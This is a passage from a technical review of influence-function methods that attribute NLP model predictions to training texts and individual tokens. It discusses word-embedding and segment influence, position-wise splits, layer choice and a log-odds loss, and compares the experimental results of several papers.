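The standard deviations are between 0.003 and 0.007, so the lead over the last-layer methods is far too large to be retraining noise. Removing the ten most helpful texts by word-embedding influence changed the predictions more than removing the top 100 by last-layer TracIn. But much of the gain comes from looking for shared words. Removing the helpful texts picked by TF-IDF had 67% of the effect of removing those picked by word-embedding influence on Toxicity, and 54% on AG News.

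The standard deviations probably understate the uncertainty, because Yeh and colleagues obtained them by resampling the retraining runs. The figure for removing harmful Toxicity comments rose from 0.122 in the preprint to 0.149 in the later version, a difference of nearly seven standard deviations. The setup may have changed, or the result may depend heavily on which 40 comments they test.

These two experiments also used a tiny BERT with two layers and 128-dimensional embeddings, in which most of the weights are word embeddings. The MNLI result matters more because it uses the full training set and the 12-layer BERT-Base. With 30 test pairs and up to 5,000 deletions, the preprint reports −0.198 for the top-ten version when helpful pairs were removed, 0.006 for last-layer TracIn and −0.004 for TF-IDF. The standard deviations are 0.014 to 0.020. Shared words alone don't help here, so the gradients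 must add something.

The RoBERTa results are weaker evidence. On Toxicity, their standard deviations range from 0.013 to 0.027, and word-embedding influence outperforms the last-layer methods by only about one or two standard deviations.

All of these tests remove whole examples. They support using the total score to rank training texts, but their results would be the same if the method divided each total among the shared words at random.

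### Replacing one word in each text

One experiment in the paper's appendix uses the split. Yeh and colleagues took 40 Toxicity comments that the model had misclassified with some uncertainty. For each one, they found the 200 most harmful training comments, replaced the most negatively scored word in each with a padding token (meaningless filler), and retrained the model. This corrected the mistake 70% of the time and lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.02%.

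For comparison, they chose the comments with last-layer influence functions and the words with the gradient of the influence score. That corrected 30% of the mistakes, but so did retraining on unchanged data, because the model had already been unsure about these comments. So the gradient-based choice of words had no measurable effect, while the word-embedding scores corrected an additional 40% of the mistakes.

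This is encouraging, since each edited comment keeps its label and all but one of its words. However, the two methods chose different comments as well as different words, so we can't tell which choice made the difference. The experiment lacks a control that replaces another shared word in the same 200 comments. The word with the most negative score is also often an obvious candidate. For one non-toxic test comment, the top two harmful training comments were toxic and contained the word "kill", as did the test comment. Someone looking for shared words that are common in toxic comments might have picked "kill" too.

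The experiment also doesn't measure what the word's term estimates, because the term concerns a change to one embedding, while replacing the word changes the input to every layer.

### Synonyms and texts with no shared words

If a training review calls a film "dull" and a test review calls it "boring", the score has no term that directly links the two words. Yeh and colleagues tried to fix this by matching words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Each word can have at most one partner, and an assignment algorithm chooses the pairs that maximize the sum of absolute gradient products. In the preprint, matching made little difference. It changed the result for removing helpful Toxicity comments from −0.105 to −0.103, and the result on AG News from −0.148 to −0.142.

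The synonym version also includes a term pairing "dull" with "boring" that doesn't correspond to any training update. A gradient step on the "dull" review doesn't change the embedding of "boring", so the model can learn about "boring" from this review only through changes to other layers.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether the method can find influence without shared words by limiting the candidates for each test comment to the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap. The result depended on whether training could change the embeddings.

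| Method | Frozen, helpful removed | Frozen, harmful removed | Trained, helpful removed | Trained, harmful removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, last layer | −0.006 | 0.010 | 0.001 | −0.013 |
| Word-embedding influence | −0.018 | 0.026 | 0.002 | −0.003 |
| Same, without start and end tokens | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.006 | −0.004 |

With frozen embeddings, word-embedding influence had a small effect in the right direction, but the effect disappeared without the start and end tokens. With trained embeddings, no method had the expected effect. Yeh and colleagues suggest that freezing the embeddings keeps similar words similar. If "dull" and "boring" start with the same embedding and it stays fixed, whatever the upper layers learn from one word applies equally to the other. Training the embeddings may pull the two words apart.

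But frozen embeddings receive no updates, so no influence passes through them. So in the one setting where the method found influence without shared words, its score can't estimate influence through the embeddings. It instead measures similarity between texts, which happens to predict influence through the other layers. Han and colleagues' BERT classifiers, which kept the embeddings fixed, would have the same problem.

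### Later evidence on the choice of layer

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, also found that TracIn worked best on the embedding layer. They looked for the training sentences that taught a language model a given fact, such as where someone was born. They scored each method by averaging one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so 100% means a correct sentence always comes first. TracIn reached 49% on the fine-tuned model, while BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, reached 78% without using the model. Perhaps the embedding layer did well because this task rewards word overlap. On invented facts with several spellings for each name, TracIn did better than BM25 (100% against 88%).

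Shared tokens can also mislead. *FASTTRACK* (2024), a paper on the same task, reports that TracIn tends to retrieve sentences with the same masked token, probably because that token produces similar gradients.

Vitel and Chhabra give the most direct reply to Yeh and colleagues. They flipped 20% of the labels in eight language-understanding tasks and trained four models. They then scored the training texts using a given layer, removed the 30% with the lowest scores, and retrained. They compared layers in pairs on the same task and random seed. For TracIn on RoBERTa-Large, the embeddings did best, winning 54% of their comparisons, while the classification head won 17%. On the much larger Mistral 7B, the first quarter of the attention layers won 61%, the embeddings 50% and the head 20%. Other influence scores also tended to work best on attention layers. The last layer therefore looks like a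 poor choice, though the embeddings aren't always the best one.

Small differences in these win rates probably mean little. Vitel and Chhabra list TracIn on the embedding table and TracIn-WE as separate methods, but according to Yeh and colleagues' derivation, the two should give the same score. Yet their win rates differ by up to 11 percentage points (40% and 51% for Qwen-2.5 1.5B). Either the implementations differ or the comparisons are noisy.

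Changing how the scores are combined may also be a simpler remedy for the last layer's weakness than changing layers. Vitel and Chhabra replaced averaging with voting, where each validation text's votes go to the training texts with the lowest scores for it, and last-layer TracIn rose from 12th to joint first place on Mistral. Voting ignores the size of the scores, so a few badly fitted training texts cannot dominate the result.

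Their experiments differ from Yeh and colleagues' in two ways that limit the comparison. They froze the embeddings during training, so the embedding scores again describe updates that never happened. They also tested how well each layer finds mislabelled texts for a whole validation set, rather than how well it explains one prediction.

Other work doesn't settle which layers to use either. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, ranked training examples for a question-answering model by each example's influence on itself. Rankings from the last two layers of the encoder and decoder were more consistent between training runs than rankings from the first two (Spearman correlations of 0.93 and 0.78), but less consistent between a smaller and a larger model (0.43 and 0.63). For choosing fine-tuning data for language models, *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant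 Gradient Attribution* (2026) favours the middle layers.

None of these later experiments tests the split into words. Even if middle layers give better totals, those totals are harder to split by word, because every text uses all of the layers' weights and no weight belongs to a particular word. The gradients can still be split by position in the text, but each position in a middle layer already carries information from the words around it.

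## Token influence where every token has a label

A named-entity tagger labels every token in a text. It might mark "Real Madrid" as an organisation in one sentence and "Madrid" as a location in another. Each label is a separate piece of training data, so a researcher can remove one without changing the words. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define segment influence as the effect that removing the labels of some tokens in a training text has on the prediction for some tokens in a test text.

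Most of their experiments use CoNLL, a set of news articles with four kinds of entity: people, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names. Each kind has two tags, one for the first token of a name and one for the rest. A ninth tag marks tokens outside any name.

### Scoring a whole sequence of tags

A tagger that chose each tag independently could produce impossible sequences, such as the second token of a person's name with no first token before it. Jain and colleagues therefore use a conditional random field (CRF), an output layer that scores all the tags of a text together. Let $f_t$ be the model's representation of token $t$ and $y_t$ its tag. The score of a tag sequence $y$ for a text $x$ is

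$$s(y,x) = \sum_t W_{y_t}\cdot f_t + \sum_t A_{y_{t-1},\,y_t}.$$

The weights $W$ measure how well each tag fits its token, and the weights $A$ measure how well each tag follows the one before. The probability of the sequence is

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{s(y,x)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ adds up $e^{s}$ over every possible tag sequence. A text of 20 tokens has about $10^{19}$ of them. But each tag interacts only with its neighbours, so software can compute the sum by moving through the text one token at a time.

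### Removing a label by summing over it

The training loss of a tagged text is $L(z) = -\log p(y\mid x)$. Let $S$ be the segment whose tags we want to remove, $y_S$ its tags and $y_{-S}$ all the others. Without $y_S$, the model can learn only from the remaining tags, whose probability is a sum over every way of filling the gap:

$$p(y_{-S}\mid x) = \sum_{y'_S} p(y'_S,\,y_{-S}\mid x).$$

The product rule of probability says that $p(y\mid x) = p(y_{-S}\mid x)\,p(y_S\mid y_{-S},x)$. Taking minus the logarithm and rearranging gives

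$$-\log p(y_{-S}\mid x) = L(z) - C(z_S), \qquad C(z_S) = -\log p(y_S\mid y_{-S},x).$$

$C(z_S)$ is the conditional loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the segment's tags given all the other tags. Removing the segment's tags subtracts exactly this amount from the training loss.

Suppose the text is "Real Madrid", both tokens belong to an organisation, and we ignore the distinction between first and later tokens. The model gives these probabilities:

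| Tag of "Real" | Tag of "Madrid" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Organisation | 0.60 |
| Organisation | Location | 0.10 |
| Outside | Organisation | 0.05 |
| Outside | Location | 0.25 |

The loss is $-\ln 0.60 = 0.51$. If we remove the tag from "Madrid", the first two rows both count as correct, and the loss falls to $-\ln 0.70 = 0.36$. The difference of 0.15 is the conditional loss of that tag.

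The same calculation for "Real" gives 0.08. The two conditional losses add to 0.23, but removing both tags removes the entire loss of 0.51. In general, then, the segment influence scores of single tokens need not sum to the score of the text. They would if the tagger chose each tag independently, because the loss would then be a sum over tokens.

### The influence formula

From here the weighting argument is the same as for whole examples, with the conditional loss $C(z_S)$ in place of the training text's loss. On the test side, Jain and colleagues likewise replace the loss of the whole text with the conditional loss of the segment $S'$ they want to explain. The segment influence is

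$$\mathcal{I}(S,S') = \frac{1}{n}\nabla C(z_{\text{test},S'},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla C(z_S,\hat\theta).$$

A positive score means that the training tags lower the loss on the test segment. (Jain and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

This formula approximates the exact value, which is found by subtracting the conditional loss and retraining the model. If the rest of the model is linear, the loss of a fully tagged text is convex. Even then, the loss with some tags removed may not be convex, because it is a difference between two convex functions. Retraining could therefore end in a different minimum from the one the formula describes, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

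For their transformer, BigBird, they simplify the formula a good deal. They leave out the Hessian and use only the gradients of the CRF's own weights, $W$ and $A$. For single tokens, the part that comes from $W$ is

$$\big[(p_{\text{test}} - y_{\text{test}})\cdot(p - y)\big]\,\big[f_{\text{test}}\cdot f\big],$$

where $p$ now holds the tag probabilities of one token, given the tags on either side, and $y$ has a 1 for its actual tag. This is the last-layer score for whole texts again, except that every quantity belongs to a single token.

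Even this version needs a lot of storage. One gradient takes 27 kilobytes, which comes to about 9 gigabytes for all the tokens in CoNLL and 240 gigabytes for all the segments. Storing $p - y$ and $f$ separately and multiplying them when needed would cut the storage for tokens by a factor of nine.

### Four hundred removals

Jain and colleagues compared the formula with retraining, though only for a linear model. The model's inputs were fixed word embeddings and simple features, such as part of speech and capitalisation, for each token and its neighbours. They trained it on 1,000 CoNLL examples until the gradient was almost exactly zero.

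They then picked 20 validation tokens that the model had tagged wrongly and took the 20 training tokens with the largest absolute influence on each. For each of these 400 training tokens, they subtracted its conditional loss, retrained the model and measured the change in loss on all 20 validation tokens. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89.

This tests a token score properly, because it makes the change that the score describes and measures the result. But a training token chosen for its effect on one validation token probably has little effect on most of the other 19, so many of the points should lie near zero, and a few large effects can then largely determine the correlation. A high Pearson correlation also doesn't rule out predictions that are consistently too small. Jain and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to numerical problems in inverting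 the Hessian.

The bigger limitation is that the test used a linear model. Influence functions already work well for linear models trained to a minimum, but BigBird is not linear and is probably not at a minimum. The test also used the inverse Hessian, which the BigBird experiments leave out. The 0.89 is therefore weak evidence that the scores in the rest of the paper are accurate.

Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, retrained Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small transformer language model in which each token to be predicted has its own loss term, leaving out one token at a time. They did this for ten tokens from each of ten training texts. Most removals changed the weights by less than $10^{-4}$, and some tokens with large gradients had little or no effect. Liu and Yang measured only how far the weights moved, so we can't tell from their test whether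 a token score predicts the change in loss on a test text. But their results are a reason for caution about any score that grows with the size of the gradient, as the simplified segment influence does.

Liu and Yang's experiments also suggest how leaving out the Hessian can affect influence scores. They trained language models on biographies of invented people, asked for details such as a date of birth, and used influence scores to find the biography behind each correct answer. Deleting biographies one at a time and retraining confirmed that the expected biography was the most influential. On Qwen1.5-0.5B, plain gradient products never found it, while EK-FAC, a method that approximates the inverse Hessian, found it 45% of the time. However, their own method found it 70% of the time without a Hessian, mainly by scaling every token's gradient to the same length before adding them up. Tokens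 with oversized gradients seem to have caused much of the plain gradient products' failure. In the BigBird scores, a tag that the model fits badly has a large $p - y$, so a similar correction might help there.

### A planted token and its neighbour

For BigBird, Jain and colleagues used a planted artifact instead of retraining. They inserted an artificial token into part of the CoNLL training data so that it predicted a person tag for the word to its right. When they inserted the token into 10% of the validation texts, the tagger marked every word that followed it as a person.

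For every one of these predictions, the training token with the highest segment influence was next to a planted artifact. Whole-example influence ranked a text containing the artifact first 26.3% of the time. However, the two methods differ in both the training unit they score and the test output they score it against. Whole-example influence scores an entire training text by its effect on all the tags of the test text, including the wrong person tag. Scoring whole training texts by their effect on that tag alone might have closed much of the gap.

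Nearest-neighbour search also found the artifact. It looks for the training token whose representation is most similar to the test token's, and uses neither gradients nor tags. The artifact presumably gives the tokens right after it similar representations, which makes them easy to match. So the experiment shows that looking at single tokens helps, but it gives no reason to prefer influence over similarity.

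### Annotation errors in CoNLL

CoNLL contains many annotation errors, and other researchers have published corrections. Jain and colleagues tested whether segment influence could find the affected documents using ten corrected validation examples. They scored each training token by averaging its ten most harmful influences on the validation tokens, then took the mean or maximum of these scores over each document. This worked well, but so did ranking documents by their average token loss, which requires no corrected examples.

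Jain and colleagues suspected that influence would be more useful for errors with a pattern. In CoNLL, annotators often tagged sports teams as locations. They started from a corrected version of the data and put this error back into 20 of the 105 training documents that begin with the word "SOCCER". They also gave random tags to the entities in 100 other documents. This time, all ten validation documents were about soccer.

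The influence methods did slightly worse than simple measures such as the loss on the random errors, but much better on the soccer errors. Whole-example influence did almost as well as segment influence on the soccer errors. The soccer validation set also provided the influence methods with information that the loss didn't use. About 2% of CoNLL's 879 training documents had the soccer error, compared with 19% of those that begin with "SOCCER", so a method that merely retrieved soccer documents would have looked good.

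### Dosages in EBM-NLP

Segment influence shows its clearest advantage on EBM-NLP, a set of clinical trial abstracts in which annotators marked the patients, treatments and outcomes. The crowdworkers who annotated the training abstracts sometimes marked the dose as part of the treatment, as with "25 mg base/kg" of chloroquine, and sometimes left it out, as with "7.5 ml/kg" of dextran-70. The medical professionals who annotated the test abstracts left doses out.

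Jain and colleagues took doses in the test abstracts that the model had wrongly marked as part of a treatment. A good explanation would show that the training data label doses inconsistently. The most helpful training text should contain a dose labeled as outside the treatment, and the most harmful one should contain a dose labeled as inside it. The table shows how often each method met these conditions. In the last column, the highest-ranked tokens themselves had to be the conflicting doses.

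| Method | Helpful text | Harmful text | Both texts | Both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-example influence | 68.7% | 58.3% | 35.4% | – |
| Segment influence | 97.9% | 100% | 97.9% | 85.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 97.9% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

Whole-example influence tended to return texts on unrelated topics. For a dose of aspirin, its top harmful example was about cooling patients during brain surgery. For a dose of another drug, segment influence returned a harmful example that began "The dose of oral famotidine was 2 mg/kg/day".

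Segment influence does only slightly better than nearest-neighbour search at the token level. All the percentages are multiples of 1/48, so there were probably 48 test doses, and 85.4% and 83.3% would be 41 and 40 of them.

The nearest-neighbour figures needed an extra step. The least similar training token doesn't work as a harmful example, so Jain and colleagues searched separately for the most similar token with the same tag as the test token and the most similar one with a different tag. They present this as a way to check a suspected inconsistency, whereas influence scores find both sides of the conflict without a prior suspicion. But the rule isn't specific to doses, so a researcher could apply it to any mistake. It also closely resembles the simplified influence formula, in which the first bracket is usually positive for matching tags and negative for different ones, and the second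 bracket measures similarity, so it isn't surprising that the two methods perform about equally well.

### From many labels to one

A classifier that gives one label to a whole text has only that label to remove. The probabilities of the label's possible values sum to 1, and $-\log 1 = 0$, so removing the label removes the text's entire loss. Segment influence is then the same as ordinary whole-example influence.

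The algebra of weighted loss terms does carry over to words. Masked-span influence relies on it, with $L(z) - L(z_{\setminus s})$ in the place of the conditional loss. What doesn't carry over is the natural meaning of removal. A tagger assigns probabilities to tags, so it can sum over a missing one. A classifier assigns no probabilities to the words of its input. To sum over a missing word, we would need a second model $q$ to say which words $w$ could fill the gap at position $t$, and the loss would become

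$$-\log\sum_w q(w\mid x_{-t})\;p(y\mid x_{t\to w}),$$

where $x_{-t}$ is the text with the gap and $x_{t\to w}$ is the text with $w$ in it. This is a sensible definition, but the score would depend on $q$ as well as on the classifier. A mask token avoids the second model and brings in an arbitrary input instead.

Removing a tag also leaves the word in the text, where it still affects the representations of the words around it. The planted artifact caused the wrong predictions, but the word beside it got the highest score because that word carried the misleading tag. A person still had to look at the neighbouring words and notice the artifact. In a text classifier, we would want to find the artifact itself, and no choice of labels to remove would single it out.

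For language models, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) separates a token's role as a target from its role as an input, and calls the influence of an input token "a little ambiguous" to define. Changing an input word is also less predictable. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) points out that replacing a token changes the transformer's computation in a discrete jump, and that the effect depends on the context.

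Even when a token is treated as a prediction target, dropping its loss term differs from removing a tag from a CRF, because the loss term depends only on the earlier tokens, while the CRF's conditional loss uses the tags on both sides. Jain and colleagues considered extending their definition to models that generate text. For each token, they would have to try every word in the vocabulary and recompute the probability of everything after it, which may be infeasible for a large vocabulary.

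Researchers who study language models therefore usually work with each token's loss term separately. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* makes small random changes to the weights and measures whether the losses of two tokens rise and fall together. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, this method links words with their translations, such as "She" and the French "elle", and numerals with their spellings, such as "3" and "three". These pairs are plausible, but the paper's retraining tests remove whole examples, so they don't show that dropping one token's loss term would change the prediction of the other.

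## Splitting the score by position inside the network

A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so the gradient for those weights is a sum with one term per position. Position-wise influence uses this sum to divide a training text's score among its tokens, even though no term in the classifier's loss belongs to a single word. The method needs no masks or second derivatives.

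### One gradient term per position

Most of a transformer's weights are in linear layers, which multiply a vector by a matrix $W$. Let $a_t$ be the vector that enters such a layer at position $t$, let $h_t = Wa_t$ be the vector that comes out, and let $b_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_t$. A small increase in the weight $W_{ij}$ changes entry $i$ of $h_t$ in proportion to entry $j$ of $a_t$, and this happens at every position. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

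$$\nabla_W L(z) = \sum_t b_t\,a_t^\top.$$

The influence score is $1/n$ times the dot product of the training gradient with $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$, which doesn't depend on the training text. If $U$ is the part of that vector for this layer, arranged in the same shape as $W$, the layer contributes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t b_t^\top U\,a_t.$$

The position-wise influence of token $t$ is its term in this sum, added up over all layers. The influences of all positions add up to the text's score, so the method has additivity by construction. The method works with any approximation to the Hessian, or with none, because the score is linear in the training gradient.

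Suppose a layer has a single weight and a text has three tokens, with inputs of 2, 1 and 3 and output gradients of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The three terms of the weight gradient are −1, 0.2 and 0.3. If $U/n$ is −2, the tokens get scores of 2, −0.4 and −0.6. These add up to the text's score of 1, so a single token's score can be larger than the text's.

Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues describe this split in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* and use it to draw heatmaps over the training passages of language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Scores on the embedding table are a special case in which the input at each position is the token's identity.

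Splitting the score takes relatively little extra computation because software already computes $a_t$ and $b_t$ to get the full gradient. One feed-forward matrix in BERT-Base has about 2.4 million weights, but the gradient term for one position depends only on the 3,840 numbers in $a_t$ and $b_t$. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Steven Yu, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues report that computing token scores for 2,500 documents with a 4-billion-parameter model added about 45% to the running time of EK-FAC. Masking the words of those documents one at a time would take hundreds of extra gradients per document.

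### A position is not a word

Grosse and colleagues warn that a position's share of the score isn't the influence of the token at that position. The input $a_t$ already contains information from other tokens, and $b_t$ depends on everything the network later does with the output. They give the example of a network whose attention layers collect information in punctuation marks. If the meaning of "unfulfilling" has moved to the full stop by layer 5, the full stop gets the score in the layers above. Deleting "unfulfilling" from the review would remove the information, but deleting the full stop might only make the network collect it somewhere else.

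In language models, the highlighted position is also one token too early, because the model uses each position to predict the next token. If a passage is influential because it trains the model to predict "George" after "President", the heatmap marks "President". Grosse and colleagues also found the signs of individual token scores hard to interpret. They use the heatmaps mainly to find the sentence or paragraph that matters.

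Grosse and colleagues therefore tried two definitions closer to deletion. The first removes the token's loss term, to measure its influence as a prediction target. The second shrinks the token's embedding towards zero, to measure its influence as an input, though they don't find this choice fully satisfying. The most influential passage for the statement "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" contained the same sentence. The position-wise heatmap marked "of", which they call seemingly irrelevant, although the model predicts "hydrogen" from that position. The input version gave the highest score to "water" and the target version to "hydrogen". These results look sensible, but the paper shows them for only two queries and doesn't test them by retraining. Its quantitative tests evaluate the scores of whole passages.

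A text classifier doesn't predict its own tokens, so only the input version carries over. It is the same quantity as $s_t\cdot e_t$, the gradient of the influence score multiplied by the token's embedding. What Grosse and colleagues add is a way to compute it without second derivatives. Let $u = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ and let $\alpha$ be a small number. Then

$$s_t \approx \frac{1}{n\alpha}\Big[\nabla_{e_t}L(z,\hat\theta+\alpha u)-\nabla_{e_t}L(z,\hat\theta)\Big].$$

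A researcher can directly compute how a word's embedding affects the score with little more work than the position split takes. The calculation needs two ordinary gradient computations per training text, one with the trained weights and one with slightly shifted weights, and covers all the tokens at once. The shift depends only on the test text.

### Where the gradient of a BERT classifier arises

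BERT adds a start token, usually called CLS, to the front of every text. The standard classification head computes label probabilities from the top layer's vector for this token alone. If $f$ is that vector and the head is a single linear layer, the head's gradient is $(p-y)f^\top$. This gradient has only one term, at the start token's position, so the position split gives the entire score to the start token and zero to every word.

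The head's gradient has no separate part for each word, so influence computed on the head alone can't be divided among words in this way. This applies to the last-layer scores that Pezeshkpour and colleagues, among others, used to save time. The words still affect those scores, because $f$ depends on all of them, and masking words or differentiating with respect to their embeddings can measure that effect.

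A head that averages the top-layer vectors of all $T$ tokens is different. Its gradient is

$$\sum_t \frac{1}{T}(p-y)f_t^\top,$$

so each position gets a share that depends on how well its vector $f_t$ matches the test text. Two classifiers with almost the same predictions could thus give completely different heatmaps, because of a design choice in the head.

The same reasoning applies to the top transformer layer. Attention computes a query vector at each position, compares it with the key vector from every position, and uses the resulting attention weights to average the value vectors. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Since the classification head uses only the start token's output, the word positions in the top layer affect the loss only through their keys and values; their queries, attention outputs and feed-forward results have no effect.

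For the values, we can write the contribution explicitly. Let $x_t$ be the vector entering the top layer at position $t$ and let $\alpha_t$ be the attention weight from the start token to that position. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the averaged value vector, and $U$ is now the part of $u$ for the value matrix, the position's share is

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{n}\,g^\top U\,x_t.$$

A word that gets almost no attention from the start token gets a score near zero here, even if it changed the vectors of its neighbours in a lower layer.

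| Weights | Positions with a gradient term | Input at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Classification head | Start token | A mixture of the whole text |
| Top layer: queries, attention output, feed-forward network | Start token | A mixture of the whole text |
| Top layer: keys and values | All | A mixture of the whole text |
| Middle layers | All | A mixture of the whole text |
| First layer: queries, keys and values | All | The token's own embedding and position |

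In the kind of language model Grosse and colleagues studied, each position contains information only from the tokens before it. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so every position can contain information from the whole text after the first attention layer. Han and colleagues train only the last four layers and the output layer, so the text passes through eight attention layers before it reaches any weight that the score covers.

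Only the first layer's queries, keys and values have inputs that belong to one token. Even there, $b_t$ depends on all the layers above, and so on the other words. We can choose layers that tie a share more closely to a word, but whichever layers we choose, the share doesn't estimate the effect of removing that word.

### Tracing invented facts

Position-wise scores could still be useful for finding the right training texts. Yu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a language model, on made-up facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each one. In their simplest task, a function f7 returns the token v7 for every input. Each document explains one function in 109 to 170 words, in a style such as a tutorial or a cheat sheet. The test asks for the function's output in a phrasing that none of these documents use.

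A harder version adds one distractor line to each document. The line copies the test question's phrasing and ends in the right answer, v7, but is about a different function.

Yu and colleagues argue that the usual scores fail because only a few tokens in a document carry the evidence, and averaging over all the tokens obscures them. They propose two changes. The simpler one is to average only the ten highest token scores.

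The other change replaces the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the standard loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$. Yu and colleagues use the negative log-odds instead:

$$L_{\text{lo}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \nabla L = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{lo}}.$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is the log-odds gradient multiplied by $1-p$. For a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence, that factor is 0.01. The tokens that state a fact are often ones the model has learned to predict well, so cross-entropy can make the gradients for the tokens of interest very small.

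The table shows the results for Grad-Dot, the dot product of gradients without a Hessian. If $N$ documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that appear in the top $N$. The first column of results is for one model with 50 facts and 50 documents per fact, where a random ranking would have a recall of 0.01. The other columns are averages over several values of $N$, with three training runs for each. In the routing task, documents teach rules for sorting objects into two queues.

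| Score of a document | One model, with distractors | Average, with distractors | Average, no distractors | Average, routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, mean of all tokens | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Cross-entropy, top ten tokens | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Log-odds, mean of all tokens | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Log-odds, sum of all tokens | – | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
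| Log-odds, top ten tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The averages suggest that document length explains part of the rise from 0.01 to 1.00. Without distractors, changing the loss is enough, and the irrelevant tokens do little harm. With distractors, taking the sum instead of the mean raises recall from 0.05 to 0.85 without selecting any tokens. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 250, so averaging divides the real document's score by a number about 20 times as large. Yu and colleagues report this effect in an appendix. Choosing the top ten tokens therefore helps mostly by removing the penalty on long documents, and only the last gain, from 0.85 to 0.99, looks like the removal of noise.

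With the log-odds loss and no distractors, the answer token was 5 to 11 times as common among the ten highest-scored positions as in the document overall. With distractors, it was 3 to 7 times as common. No other kind of token, including the function's name, exceeded 1.4 times. Yet the model can't learn anything about f7 from a document that doesn't name it, and the name distinguishes that document from a distractor with the same answer. High scores mark where the model learns to produce the answer, and the name can affect that position through attention without getting a high score of its own. Grosse and colleagues warned about this gap.

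Several other results limit the claim:

- BM25, which only matches words, had an average recall of 0.96 with distractors and 1.00 on the other two tasks. It did better than every gradient method on the routing rules, where the best of them, EK-FAC with both changes, reached 0.55.
- TrackStar, a method that rescales each document's gradient to a fixed length, reached only 0.13 with distractors and both changes. Yu and colleagues suspect that the rescaling favours short documents.
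- The number of tokens to keep is a new setting, and ordinary training data have no known answers to tune it on.
- Fine-tuning damaged the models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell from 49.5% to 19.7% for a model trained with distractors.

The models were also trained on each document between 4 and 200 times. This repetition makes $1-p$ unusually small for the documents that matter, so removing $1-p$ may help less for an ordinary model.

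### A retraining test of the log-odds loss

Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, but the model may not have needed those documents, so Yu and colleagues also ran a deletion test on a larger dataset of real facts. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. They then removed the 11,522 examples (less than 1% of the data) that a method ranked highest for these facts, and retrained the model with eight random seeds. Models retrained on all the data got 86% of the 50 facts right on average. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

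| Method | Published score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 | 23 |

(TRAK compares gradients after compressing them to a few thousand numbers.)

The log-odds loss improves all three methods by much more than the standard errors of 2 to 4 points. Selecting the top tokens makes little difference, which again suggests that its large effect on the invented facts came from the short distractors.

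Surprisingly, removing every example that states one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples selected by log-odds score lowered it much more, but also lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points on other facts of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces. Many of these examples probably teach the model how to answer a type of question, which is real influence but not evidence for a particular fact. The test supports the change of loss, but because it removes whole examples, it can't show whether the right tokens within them got the high scores.

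### Confident training texts in a classifier

In a language model, each token has its own $p$, so removing the factor $1-p$ changes which tokens stand out. In a classifier, $p is the probability of the text's one label, so every term of the gradient has the same factor $1-p$, at every position and in every layer. Changing to the log-odds loss therefore multiplies all of a text's token scores by the same number. The pattern within the text stays the same, so the change can't correct a misleading heatmap.

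The correction can greatly change the ranking of training texts, because cross-entropy gives confidently classified texts much smaller scores. It needs no new gradients, since dividing each text's score by $1-p$ gives the same result.

For a two-label classifier scored on the head alone, without a Hessian, the log-odds loss on both texts reduces the score to

$$\pm 2\,f_{\text{test}}\cdot f,$$

with a plus sign if the two labels match and a minus sign if they differ. This is similarity search with the label taken into account. It removes the problem of a few badly fitted texts topping every ranking. But the same factor is what makes mislabelled texts stand out, so a researcher looking for annotation errors would want to keep it.

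The correction applies the same factor regardless of why the model is confident, but whether it improves the estimate of influence depends on the reason. If the model learned the pattern from hundreds of similar reviews, deleting one changes little and a small score is right. If it memorised this review, deleting it could change a lot.

An accurate inverse Hessian can partly distinguish them. Consider a logistic regression with a weight that only one training text uses, with an input of 1. The text's gradient on this weight has size $1-p$, and its curvature is $p(1-p)$. Dividing the gradient by the curvature leaves $1/p$, so the score no longer shrinks toward zero as the model becomes confident. Damping brings the problem back. With 10,000 training texts and $p = 0.99$, the text adds only about $10^{-6}$ to the curvature of the average loss. Damping of 0.003 is about 3,000 times as large,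 so the damped score is again almost proportional to $1-p$. Scores computed at the final weights without a Hessian have the same problem. TracIn is less affected if it includes checkpoints from before the model became confident.

### Scores from each token's loss

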